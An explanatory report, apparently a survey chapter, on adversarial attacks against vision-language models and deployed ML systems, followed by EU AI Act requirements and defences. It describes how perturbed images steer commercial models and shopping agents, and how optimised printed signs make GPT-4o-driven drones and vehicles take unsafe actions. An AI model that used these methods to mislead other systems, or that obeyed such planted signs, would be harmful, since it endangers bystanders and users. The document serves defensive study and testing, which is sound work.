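| Gemini 3.1 | Nie and colleagues, September 2026 | 38.2% | 80.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | Jia and colleagues, October 2026 | 28.5% | 69.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Jia and colleagues, October 2026 | 53.5% | 82.2% |
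| GPT-5.6 Sol | Jia and colleagues, tested August 2026 | not reported | 61.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Jia and colleagues, tested August 2026 | not reported | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Jia and colleagues, tested August 2026 | not reported | 81.2% |

M-Attack did far worse on the newer GPT models than on GPT-4o, though the stricter threshold explains part of the drop. On Claude, it did better than in 2025 despite the stricter threshold. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) likewise reports a higher success rate against Claude 4.7 (76.5%) than Claude 4.6 (69.2%). Newer models are therefore not necessarily harder to fool, and a model that resists a published attack may fail against the next one.

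Chance matches between descriptions probably don't explain the success rates. In Jia and colleagues' tests, one older, weak attack succeeded only 0.1% of the time on average against six commercial models, so the judge rarely recorded a false match. The models may have been wrong more often than the success rates indicate, because a description that fits neither picture counts as a failed attack.

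It is less certain that people would miss the changes. Redgrave and Czajka's participants, who knew what to look for, spotted more than 80% of changes at 8/255, half the budget used here. When Nie and colleagues reduced their budget to 8/255, their attack's average success rate on six commercial models fell from 81.4% to 47.7%. A casual viewer, though, would probably still see the source picture and mistake any faint texture for poor image quality.

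The errors extend beyond captions. Nie and colleagues asked six commercial models questions about ordinary photographs, and the attack cut the models' average accuracy from 60.7% to 16.1%. They also tested image moderation, where a model decides whether a picture is safe to publish. GPT-5.5's detection rate for unsafe pictures fell from 76.3% to 9.1%, and Claude Opus 4.8's from 65.7% to 1.0%. One model described a violent picture as a decorated kitchen. Someone uploading an unsafe picture has a reason to cause such an error and controls every pixel of the image.

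An attacker may not need to run a new search for every picture. *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (2026) reports that universal perturbations, which work across many pictures, can steer commercial models towards a chosen target.

Cleaning pictures before the model processes them gives only partial protection. Jia and colleagues tested six cleaning methods on 100 pairs of pictures. JPEG compression lowered the attack's average success rate from 85.5% to 80.3%, and the best method, a network trained to remove perturbations, lowered it to 58.7%. The attack was not designed to withstand these methods, so an adaptive attack would probably succeed more often.

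Accuracy on ordinary benchmarks is also a poor predictor of robustness in vision-language models. In *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025) ran white-box PGD against two open models, Llama 3.2 Vision and LLaVA-1.5. Llama 3.2 Vision started with lower accuracy, but its accuracy fell less under attack.

### From a wrong description to a wrong action

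A user who uploads an altered picture to a chatbot mostly misleads himself, but the risk grows when a model acts for one person while looking at pictures another person supplied. *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents* (Wu, Shah and colleagues, 2024) studied agents that operate a web browser on a test shop, a classified-ads site and a forum. The attacker was an ordinary seller or poster who could alter one picture of his own, which took up less than 5% of the page. He might want the agent to put his product in the shopping cart, or to treat it as having a different colour or price.

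Wu and colleagues wrote 200 such tasks, each with a script that checked whether the agent had done what the attacker wanted. Some agents use a separate captioning model to turn the pictures on a page into text. If that model is public, the attacker can compute its gradients and make it write a caption he chooses. Otherwise he has to design the perturbation on CLIP and hope it transfers. The table shows how far each attack got when GPT-4o chose the actions.

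| Agent | Attack | Captions that served the attacker | Attacker's goal achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public captioning model | White-box | 92% | 31% |
| GPT-4o writes its own captions | Transfer | 38% | 19% |
| No captions | Transfer | none used | 10% |

With the public captioning model, only about a third of the successful captions led to the action the attacker wanted. GPT-4o also received a screenshot of the page and the user's instructions, either of which could contradict the caption. The older GPT-4V was easier to mislead, and the white-box attack succeeded against it 67% of the time.

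In a simplified test of the transfer attack, a small picture on a small page fooled the model 45% of the time when it appeared alone, but 22% of the time when it appeared beside accurate text about the product. Larger pictures fooled the model more often, so Wu and colleagues suspect that phone apps, where one picture fills much of the screen, are more vulnerable.

All the tasks began on the page with the altered picture, and the researchers chose tasks that an agent could complete when nobody interfered. In real use, an agent might never open that page. However, the transfer attacks of 2026 are much stronger and would probably mislead the same agent more often. Nobody can infer from caption tests alone how often current agents would act on the error.

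Telling GPT-4o to trust the pictures over the text, or to stop if the two conflicted, did not help. Having it caption every picture separately and replace any existing caption that didn't match its own made the white-box attack almost completely ineffective. But that check means captioning more than ten pictures on most of the pages. An attacker can also use a transfer attack to manipulate GPT-4o's own captions.

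### Signs that give orders

An attacker can also write commands to the model in plain words. In *CHAI* (2025), Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues placed readable signs in front of vision-language models that control drones and vehicles. They assumed that the attacker knows the instructions given to the model and can send it test pictures, but they did not need gradients or a surrogate model.

A sign's wording alone was often not enough. A sign that read "Proceed" did not make a simulated car waiting for pedestrians move, but the same word in different colours did. Burbano and colleagues therefore searched over wording and colours together. A language model proposed a short list of phrases, and the search tried random combinations of phrases and colours on several pictures of the scene, then concentrated on the kinds that worked best. In the drone-landing task with GPT-4o, well-chosen words in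 plain black and white succeeded 25.5% of the time, and optimised colours raised this to 72.8%. Badly chosen words in optimised colours succeeded 6.3% of the time.

The first three rows below are results on pictures the search had not used. For the last two, the researchers printed the signs and photographed them with the camera of a small robotic vehicle that should have stopped for an obstacle.

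| Wrong decision sought | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone lands on a crowded roof | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Drone follows the wrong car | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Car makes an unsafe manoeuvre | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Robot proceeds, sign on the obstacle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robot proceeds, sign beside the route | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

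GPT-4o made fewer mistakes than InternVL when there was no sign and more when there was one. Burbano and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4o being better at reading text. In the robot test, GPT-4o's explanation included the risk that the vehicle could hit something if it moved forward, but the model still concluded from the sign "PROCEED ONWARD" that moving was safe.

A perturbation produces a wrong caption by making the model describe something that people cannot see in the picture. When a sign causes the failure, the model reads the words correctly but treats them as authoritative when they are not. A better encoder would help against perturbations but could make signs more effective.

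A bystander is also much more likely to notice a sign than a faint perturbation. He may not realise that the sign is an attack, or even be able to read it, since Burbano and colleagues found that signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English ("Turn izquierda") worked too. But a sign still works at a distance, in poor light and through a cheap camera, where a faint perturbation often fails. This makes signs more suitable for an attacker who can only change the scene, while an attacker who can supply an image file can use a perturbation.

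Most of the wrong decisions are gross errors, since an attentive driver would not move towards pedestrians because of a placard reading "Proceed". The car-tracking test is less clear, because the attacker wrote "POLICE SANTA CRUZ" on a civilian car, which might mislead a person too.

Ignoring all text would block attacks that use signs, but it would also make a vehicle ignore a road worker's stop sign. Accepting instructions only from known people could work in a home, but not on a public street. Burbano and colleagues conclude that the system has to judge whether an instruction is appropriate to the situation. They tested GPT-4o and a small open model, so the rates they measured may not hold for current systems.

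### Reasoning for longer

Many current models can spend extra computation on intermediate reasoning before they answer. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues tested whether this protects OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini from attacks in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025). In many cases, the share of successful attacks fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer, even without adversarial training. The researchers also found "important exceptions", and OpenAI called the results "initial evidence" when it announced them in January 2025.

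Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that longer reasoning also made smaller open models more robust, as long as attackers could not access the intermediate steps. When they could, longer reasoning consistently made the models less robust.

The evidence mostly suggests that reasoning does not protect models against altered pictures. Li and colleagues found that attacks succeeded about as often against reasoning models as against ordinary ones. The success rate was 94% against o1 and 95% against GPT-4o, and 35% against Claude 3.7 with reasoning and 37% without. Nie and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 at five levels of reasoning effort and found no consistent improvement. On GPT-5.5, their attack succeeded 64% of the time without reasoning and 70% with high effort.

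Li and colleagues suggest that this is because the reasoning takes place in text, while the paired models have similar vision components. If the encoder's features indicate a market scene, further reasoning starts from a false premise. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) supports this explanation. When Claude had to classify attacked pictures from descriptions written by a model with an undefended encoder, more reasoning did not improve its accuracy. Open models with adversarially trained encoders were more robust than the commercial reasoning models. The paper also argues that extra reasoning can help against image attacks. The two findings are compatible if the encoder preserves enough correct information to reason about.

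Agents can also use extra computation to check their actions. In tests of web agents, Wu, Shah and colleagues added an evaluator that reviewed the agent's work and could make it try again. When the evaluator saw accurate captions, the white-box attack's success rate fell from 31% to 25%. When the attack reached the evaluator too, the rate rose to 36%, because the evaluator sometimes rejected correct actions and recommended the attacker's. The corresponding rates were 26% and 38% for an agent that compared several possible actions before choosing one. A second check therefore helps when it has a source of information that the attacker does not control.

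### The dispute over measurement

Success rates depend heavily on how researchers define success. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in the position paper *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that this problem is getting worse. Ten years of work did not make models robust even to small perturbations of images, where researchers agreed on the task, how much an image could be changed and what counted as a mistake. They argue that the problems have become harder in three respects with language models.

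- Defining them: a model that writes free text has no single correct output, and attackers often face no limit on what they may change.
- Solving them: researchers cannot easily turn a vague goal such as "harmful" into a loss to optimise, and people still find better text attacks than automated searches do.
- Evaluating them: language models act as judges although they make mistakes and can themselves be attacked, and companies change their products without notice.

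The first two points apply less to altered pictures than to text, because attacks on commercial models keep a fixed budget and the attacker can still follow gradients on a surrogate. But the point about evaluation applies very well. On the same pictures, GPT-4o counts as fooled 95% of the time by one of Li and colleagues' measures and 13% by another. An improved version of M-Attack succeeded against GPT-5.4 46.5% of the time in Nie and colleagues' tests and 38.3% in Jia and colleagues' tests, which used different surrogates. A difference of a few points between two papers therefore means little. But both studies found that, on GPT-5.4, the original M-Attack succeeded less than 30% of the time and their own attacks more than 65%, a gap too large for the scoring method to explain.

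There seems to be no published rebuttal of Rando and colleagues, but the work on agents partly addresses their criticism. A script can check whether a product is in the cart, and a simulator can record which roof a drone chose, so researchers don't need a language model to decide whether the attack worked. Such tests still become outdated when a company changes its model, unless researchers name the exact version and keep the altered pictures so others can repeat the tests.

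## When a deployer must care: threat models, incidents and legal duties

A company that uses a machine learning model has to work out which attacks someone would try against its product. The AI Act of 2024 will soon require this for some products sold in the European Union. Article 15 of the Act, which applies to "high-risk" systems, mentions adversarial examples by name. These systems are mainly safety-related parts of regulated products, such as medical devices, and systems for certain sensitive uses, such as biometric identification.

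### What Article 15 requires

The European Commission's *Article 15* page gives the text, which has three main requirements.

- Accuracy: a system must reach an "appropriate" level and keep it throughout its life. The instructions for use must declare that level and how the maker measured it.
- Robustness: a system must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, in itself or its surroundings. Makers may achieve this with redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans.
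- Cybersecurity: a system must resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter its use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, makers must take measures against "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake".

The EU AI Act treats adversarial examples as a cybersecurity problem, although machine learning researchers usually call resistance to them robustness. In the Act's terms, a stop sign misread because of snow would be a robustness problem, while one misread because of stickers designed to fool the system would be a cybersecurity problem. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte et al. (2025) try to reconcile the legal terms with the technical ones and find shortcomings in the provisions.

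Article 15 sets no minimum score. It requires makers to declare accuracy, but that requirement does not mention accuracy under attack. A maker could truthfully declare 94.78% for the undefended CIFAR-10 network on the RobustBench leaderboard, even though attacks reduce its accuracy to zero.

The phrase "unauthorised third parties" is also unclear. It may not cover a dermatologist who adds noise to a patient's photograph, because he is entitled to send photographs to the insurer. A court might still decide that he has no authority to send altered ones.

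These duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name. A hospital that buys a system that reads scans is a deployer, so it must follow the provider's instructions, arrange human oversight and monitor the system, but it does not have to make the model robust itself.

### Which systems, and from when

Article 15 does not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) left its wording unchanged but postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, because the supporting standards and the national authorities were not ready. Systems for the listed sensitive uses must comply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. AI in regulated products must comply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

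A maker that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the relevant date can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. A scan reader first sold in July 2028 could therefore stay on the market for years without meeting Article 15. This exemption is poorly suited to adversarial examples, because attacks keep improving while the model stays the same.

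Article 15 clearly covers few of the systems that researchers have attacked. It does not apply directly to cars, which have their own approval rules. A malware filter like Gmail's is not on the list of sensitive uses. Medical imaging software is the most clearly covered, but the Commission may limit the requirements where medical device law already gives equal protection, and it has until 2 August 2027 to specify where.

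The Cyber Resilience Act, a separate 2024 EU law on the security of digital products, already offered a second route to compliance, and the 2026 regulation added a matching paragraph to the AI Act. A high-risk system counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if it satisfies certain conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act. Those conditions still require the maker to demonstrate the level of protection that Article 15 demands. Medical devices cannot use this route because the Cyber Resilience Act excludes them. According to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*, the first standard for that law came out on 18 November 2026.

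### Standards still in draft

Technical standards, written by the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, largely determine what a word like "appropriate" means in practice. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission checks each standard against the Act and, if satisfied, has it listed in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a maker who follows the standard complies with the law. A maker can also prove compliance in other ways, but with less certainty.

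According to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's government, by July CEN and CENELEC had published a standard on quality management, which covers how a company organises its work. Their standards on risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity were still in development.

The cybersecurity draft, CEN and CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, went out for comment in May 2026, with publication planned for January 2027. It has separate clauses on preventing, detecting and responding to adversarial attacks, and on testing. The testing clauses cover which attacks are relevant, what the attacker knows and what result counts as a pass. According to the introduction, nobody can eliminate all the risks, and the standard does not guarantee protection against every attack. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, the maker may use another and justify the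 choice in its documentation.

This approach is sensible because a hospital would learn little about the risk of a patch on a camera lens from a fixed requirement such as "90% accuracy at 8/255". But the approach leaves much to the maker's judgement. A company that assumes a weak attacker can easily pass its own test, so the stated assumptions matter as much as the score.

The robustness standard is further behind. *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page from the German standards institute DIN, shows that work on a combined standard for accuracy and robustness began in May 2025. DIN now lists robustness as a separate part, with a start date of 4 August 2026.

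To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to skip the final vote on a delayed standard if the public comment stage ends in approval. Comments then have to wait for the next version, so the first version may still contain a weakness that reviewers noticed. In November 2026, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission for more openness about how the standards bodies work (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

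### American guidance

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 15. The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues is voluntary and sets no requirements. It classifies attacks by the attacker's goal, abilities and knowledge, and by the stage of the model's life when they happen. It is more useful for describing an attack than for deciding whether a product is safe enough. A company could use its categories to write the threat model that the European draft asks for.

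In January 2025, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on medical device software that uses AI. The draft lists model evasion, along with data poisoning and model theft, among the threats that makers should address when they apply to sell a device. FDA guidance is a recommendation, but since 2023 federal law has required makers of connected devices to submit a plan for finding and fixing security weaknesses after sale.

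### Do real attackers use adversarial examples?

Gilmer and colleagues argued in 2018 that attackers usually have easier methods than adversarial examples. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over, and making the sign reader robust to stickers would not stop them. Cars have to cope with missing signs anyway, because the wind also blows them down.

Apruzzese and colleagues (2022) made a related argument in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. They examined phishing pages that had got past a commercial detector and found that the attackers had relied on simple tricks, such as cropping, masking or blurring company logos.

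*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) adds that many published attacks give the attacker implausible access. Kevin Eykholt also led the stop-sign experiments, so this criticism comes from inside the field. The paper's main example is an attack on software that looks for hospital staff snooping in patient records. The attacker, a nurse or doctor assumed to have full access to the detection model, hides a forbidden request among harmless ones. When the attacker also had complete access logs, 77% of the forbidden requests and all of the harmless requests used as cover escaped detection. With partial logs, these figures fell to 70% and 25%.

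Even the partial logs are hard to obtain. An average week's log held 82,498 requests, and the attacker had to know about 30% of them, or 24,749. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day, seven days a week, would observe 140 requests in that time. Someone in the IT department might have the rest, but Eykholt and colleagues point out that such a person could bypass the detector.

Public incident records mostly support these critics. MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, separates real incidents from exercises by researchers and lists the Cylance bypass as an exercise. One of its real incidents is a tax fraud in China that began in 2018 and did not require the attackers to compute gradients. Two people turned photographs of faces into moving video and fed it to a government face recognition system through a modified phone. The proceeds were $77 million, according to the catalogue.

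Incident records probably miss most successful attacks. A filter that wrongly passes a file raises no alarm, and a misdiagnosis caused by an altered scan looks like any other. Companies also have little reason to publicise their failures. The AI Act will require makers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, which should help, but they can't report an attack if they mistake it for an ordinary error.

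Attackers probably seldom compute gradients, as the critics say, but they do evade models by simpler means. Spammers have done so for more than twenty years, and phishers do so now. A deployer should therefore worry first about simple tricks such as added text, covered logos and repeated attempts. The cheap number-plate rim suggests that gradient attacks may also become more common as they get easier.

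### One error in 10,000

Average accuracy is a poor guide to security even if attacks are rare. Suppose a model is wrong on one input in 10,000 and handles a million inputs a day. It will make about 100 errors a day by chance, scattered among many users. But an attacker who finds one of the failing inputs can send it 1,000 times and succeed every time.

| | Inputs | Errors | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
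| Ordinary traffic | 1,000,000 | 100 | 99.99% |
| The attacker's copies | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0% |
| Both together | 1,001,000 | 1,100 | 99.89% |

If an attacker uses adversarial examples to get 1,000 fraudulent payments of $500 each past a model that screens a million payments, the attacker takes $500,000. The model's overall accuracy falls by only a tenth of a percentage point, which is easy for the operator to overlook.

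An attacker trying random inputs needs about 10,000 attempts on average to find one that makes the system fail, and about 30,000 for a 95% chance of finding one. An attacker with a good surrogate model might need only a few attempts on the real system.

The calculation assumes that the attacker can reproduce the input exactly and that the model always gives the same answer to it. This is realistic for an uploaded file, but not for a sticker that a moving car's camera records. An operator can block exact copies, though the attacker may be able to vary details that the attack doesn't depend on.

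### When a robust model is worth its cost

Raff, Benaroch and Farris argue in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2025) that most companies should not build robust models. They base this on a break-even calculation in which A is the ordinary model's accuracy, z is the accuracy lost by using a robust model, and p is the share of inputs that are attacks. An ordinary error costs cₙ and a successful attack costs cₐ.

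Raff and colleagues assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust model handles attacked inputs as well as any others. The average cost per input is then

ordinary model: cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A) + cₐp

robust model: [cₙ(1 − p) + cₐp] × (1 − A + z).

Setting these equal gives the largest loss of accuracy worth accepting:

z = cₐpA / [cₙ(1 − p) + cₐp].

If both kinds of error are equally harmful, this reduces to z = pA. In Raff and colleagues' example, a model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, so the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate, a loss of no more than 0.95 points. Adversarial training on ImageNet lowers accuracy by about 8.5 points compared with similar ordinary models, so it would not be worthwhile by this test.

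The answer changes when a successful attack does more harm than an ordinary error. The table applies the same formula to a model with 95% accuracy.

| Share of inputs that are attacks | Cost of an attack, compared with an ordinary error | Largest loss of accuracy worth accepting |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | the same | 0.95 points |
| 1% | 100 times | 47.7 points |
| 0.01% | the same | 0.01 points |
| 0.01% | 100 times | 0.94 points |
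| 0.01% | 1,000 times | 8.6 points |

Raff and colleagues accept that the costs of a model's errors can differ by orders of magnitude. A borrower who gets a loan by mistake may repay it, or a court may order him to, but a fraudster can move the money abroad. They also say attackers are less likely to target a model that a company uses only internally than one that screens customers for fraud.

The table is based on the assumptions that attacks always succeed against ordinary models and that robust models do as well under attack as on ordinary inputs. Both assumptions favour the robust model and neither holds in practice, so the true break-even loss is smaller than the table shows.

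The fixed value of p is a more serious weakness and has the opposite effect, since it can make the formula underestimate risk. Attackers repeat what works, so the share of attacks can rise sharply above the value a company measured earlier once somebody finds a reliable method. The formula is best used with several values of p, including one for the week after an attack becomes public.

In a 2020 survey of 28 companies in 11 industries, cited by Raff and colleagues, only six companies were ready to assign staff to making their models robust. For most of the others, changing the system around the model is more practical.

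### Writing down the threat model

The easiest measure is to write down who would gain from a wrong output, what that person can change and what they can learn about the model. For an insurer that pays for mole removals, the obvious attacker is a dishonest dermatologist, who controls every pixel of the photograph and learns the result of each claim. If a hospital reads its own scans, an attacker must first get into its network, so protecting the network and storing a hash of each scan may help more than retraining the model.

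A threat model is useful because it determines which tests are relevant. It does not stop any attack by itself, and a careless one can be worse than none. A deployer should be able to explain why it ruled out the attackers it did not test against, as Eykholt and colleagues did with the hospital logs.

### Testing the whole system

The driving simulations gave the strongest reason to test complete systems, because the detector's miss rate poorly predicted whether the car would run the stop sign.

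*Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, 2026) proposes a way to organise penetration tests of systems that use AI. In an ordinary penetration test, a hired expert tries to break into a computer system. Under the proposal, an attack also succeeds if the expert makes the AI act against the system's purpose without breaking in. In the paper's example, an assistant that sorts security alerts reads a planted text and downgrades a serious incident, so no analyst sees it. An ordinary model error counts only if a realistic attacker could cause it and it defeats one of the system's purposes.

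Their test report would state

- which input the attacker used and what abilities he needed
- what the AI did, and how often the attack worked
- which purpose of the system failed, and with what consequences
- how to fix the weakness.

Allahbakhsh and colleagues illustrate the method with an invented case, so there is no evidence yet that it finds more weaknesses than other methods. But the report would give a buyer most of the information that a success rate alone leaves out.

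A buyer should also ask how many times the tester tried each attack. If an attack fails in all n independent attempts, the 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Three failures rule out only rates above 63%, ten rule out rates above 26%, and it takes about 300 to rule out rates above 1%. These bounds apply only to the attack tested, so the tester should also include adaptive attacks.

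### Limiting queries

Many black-box attacks need a large number of queries. Academic tests usually let the attacker query a model freely, but in a real service such queries look very unlike normal use. Eykholt and colleagues argue that defenders should exploit the attacker's need for so many queries, and show that simple detection techniques can stop existing attacks before they succeed. They accept that the approach may not suit every application.

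GenAttack used 74,171 queries to make a classifier label a picture of a squirrel as a parking meter. With a limit of 1,000 queries a day per account, the attack would have taken 75 days on one account. An attacker with 75 accounts could still finish in a day, so the operator also has to look for similar pictures arriving from different accounts.

Query limits do much less against transfer attacks, because the attacker develops the adversarial examples almost entirely on a surrogate model. The 2026 attacks on commercial vision-language models were transfer attacks. Keeping the deployed model different from any public version, as Gmail does with a secret key in its file identifier, makes transfer harder, but somebody has to test how much harder.

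### Independent sensors and human review

A backup model protects against an attack only if the same attack does not fool it too. If two models each make one error in 10,000 inputs and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong by chance on one input in 100 million. But if half of the attacks that fool the first model also fool the second, both will be wrong on half of those attacks. A low rate of shared accidental errors is therefore little evidence that the backup will withstand an attack.

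Different types of sensor should share fewer weaknesses than two cameras, but combining them does not guarantee safety. In simulations, attacks on the cameras alone crippled two driving systems that also had other sensors. *Data Manipulation Attacks Against Machine Learning Integrated Cyber-Physical Systems* (Choi, Alfeld and Ma, 2026) cites further successful attacks on vehicles that combined several sensors. The maker should test the system with one sensor giving false data and check that the others can overrule it. Remembering signs can also help protect a car from attacks that hide them, though it makes the car easier to fool with false ones.

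Human review works well when a person can tell the right answer from the input. Radiologists can disregard faint noise, but they mostly miss a tumour that an attacker has removed from a scan. Reviewers also have to see at least a random sample of the cases that the model is confident about. If an insurer reviews a random 2% of approved claims and a dermatologist submits 100 false ones, there is an 87% chance that at least one will reach a reviewer. The reviewer must then judge the photograph before seeing the model's answer.

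### Failing safely

Article 15 mentions fail-safe plans, but which response is safe depends on what the attacker wants. Choi and colleagues describe an attacker who wants a self-driving car to stop. If the car is programmed to slow down for any hazard, one false obstacle may be enough. If it is programmed to overtake where it can, it drives round the false obstacle, and the attacker has to fake a blockage across several lanes.

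They model the car as a set of states, such as keeping its lane, slowing down and stopping. Suppose that in a given state the attacker can force a chosen action with probability α, and that the car would take the action anyway with probability P. The total probability is

α + (1 − α) × P.

If the attacker succeeds 30% of the time and the car would otherwise brake 10% of the time, it brakes 37% of the time. The attacker then chooses the sequence of actions most likely to end in a stop. This work in progress uses a simplified car and assumed probabilities, but it shows why hardening one model may not help much, since the attacker can get the same result another way.

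A fail-safe response should do little harm when triggered by mistake. A malware filter can hold a doubtful file for a slower scan, which delays the recipient by a few seconds. An emergency stop on a motorway is far more dangerous, so a car that detects a doubtful obstacle should, if it has time, slow down gradually while it checks other evidence.

### When not to rely on a model

No available measure makes a model safe against every attack, so some decisions should not depend on a model alone. This is clearest when a stranger can control the input, a single error can do irreversible harm, and no independent check can stop the error. A drone that chooses its landing place using only a vision-language model meets all three conditions. In most tests, readable signs made GPT-4o choose a crowded roof. Until a maker can show that a current model resists such signs, the drone needs a separate system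 that detects people and can block the landing.

Image moderation is less clear-cut because uploaders can attack the model, but users can report a picture that gets through and the site can remove it. The model is still useful as a first filter, as long as the site doesn't treat its approval as proof that a picture is safe. Later removal is not enough when even one viewing does serious harm, as with images of child abuse, so the site then needs other checks before publication.
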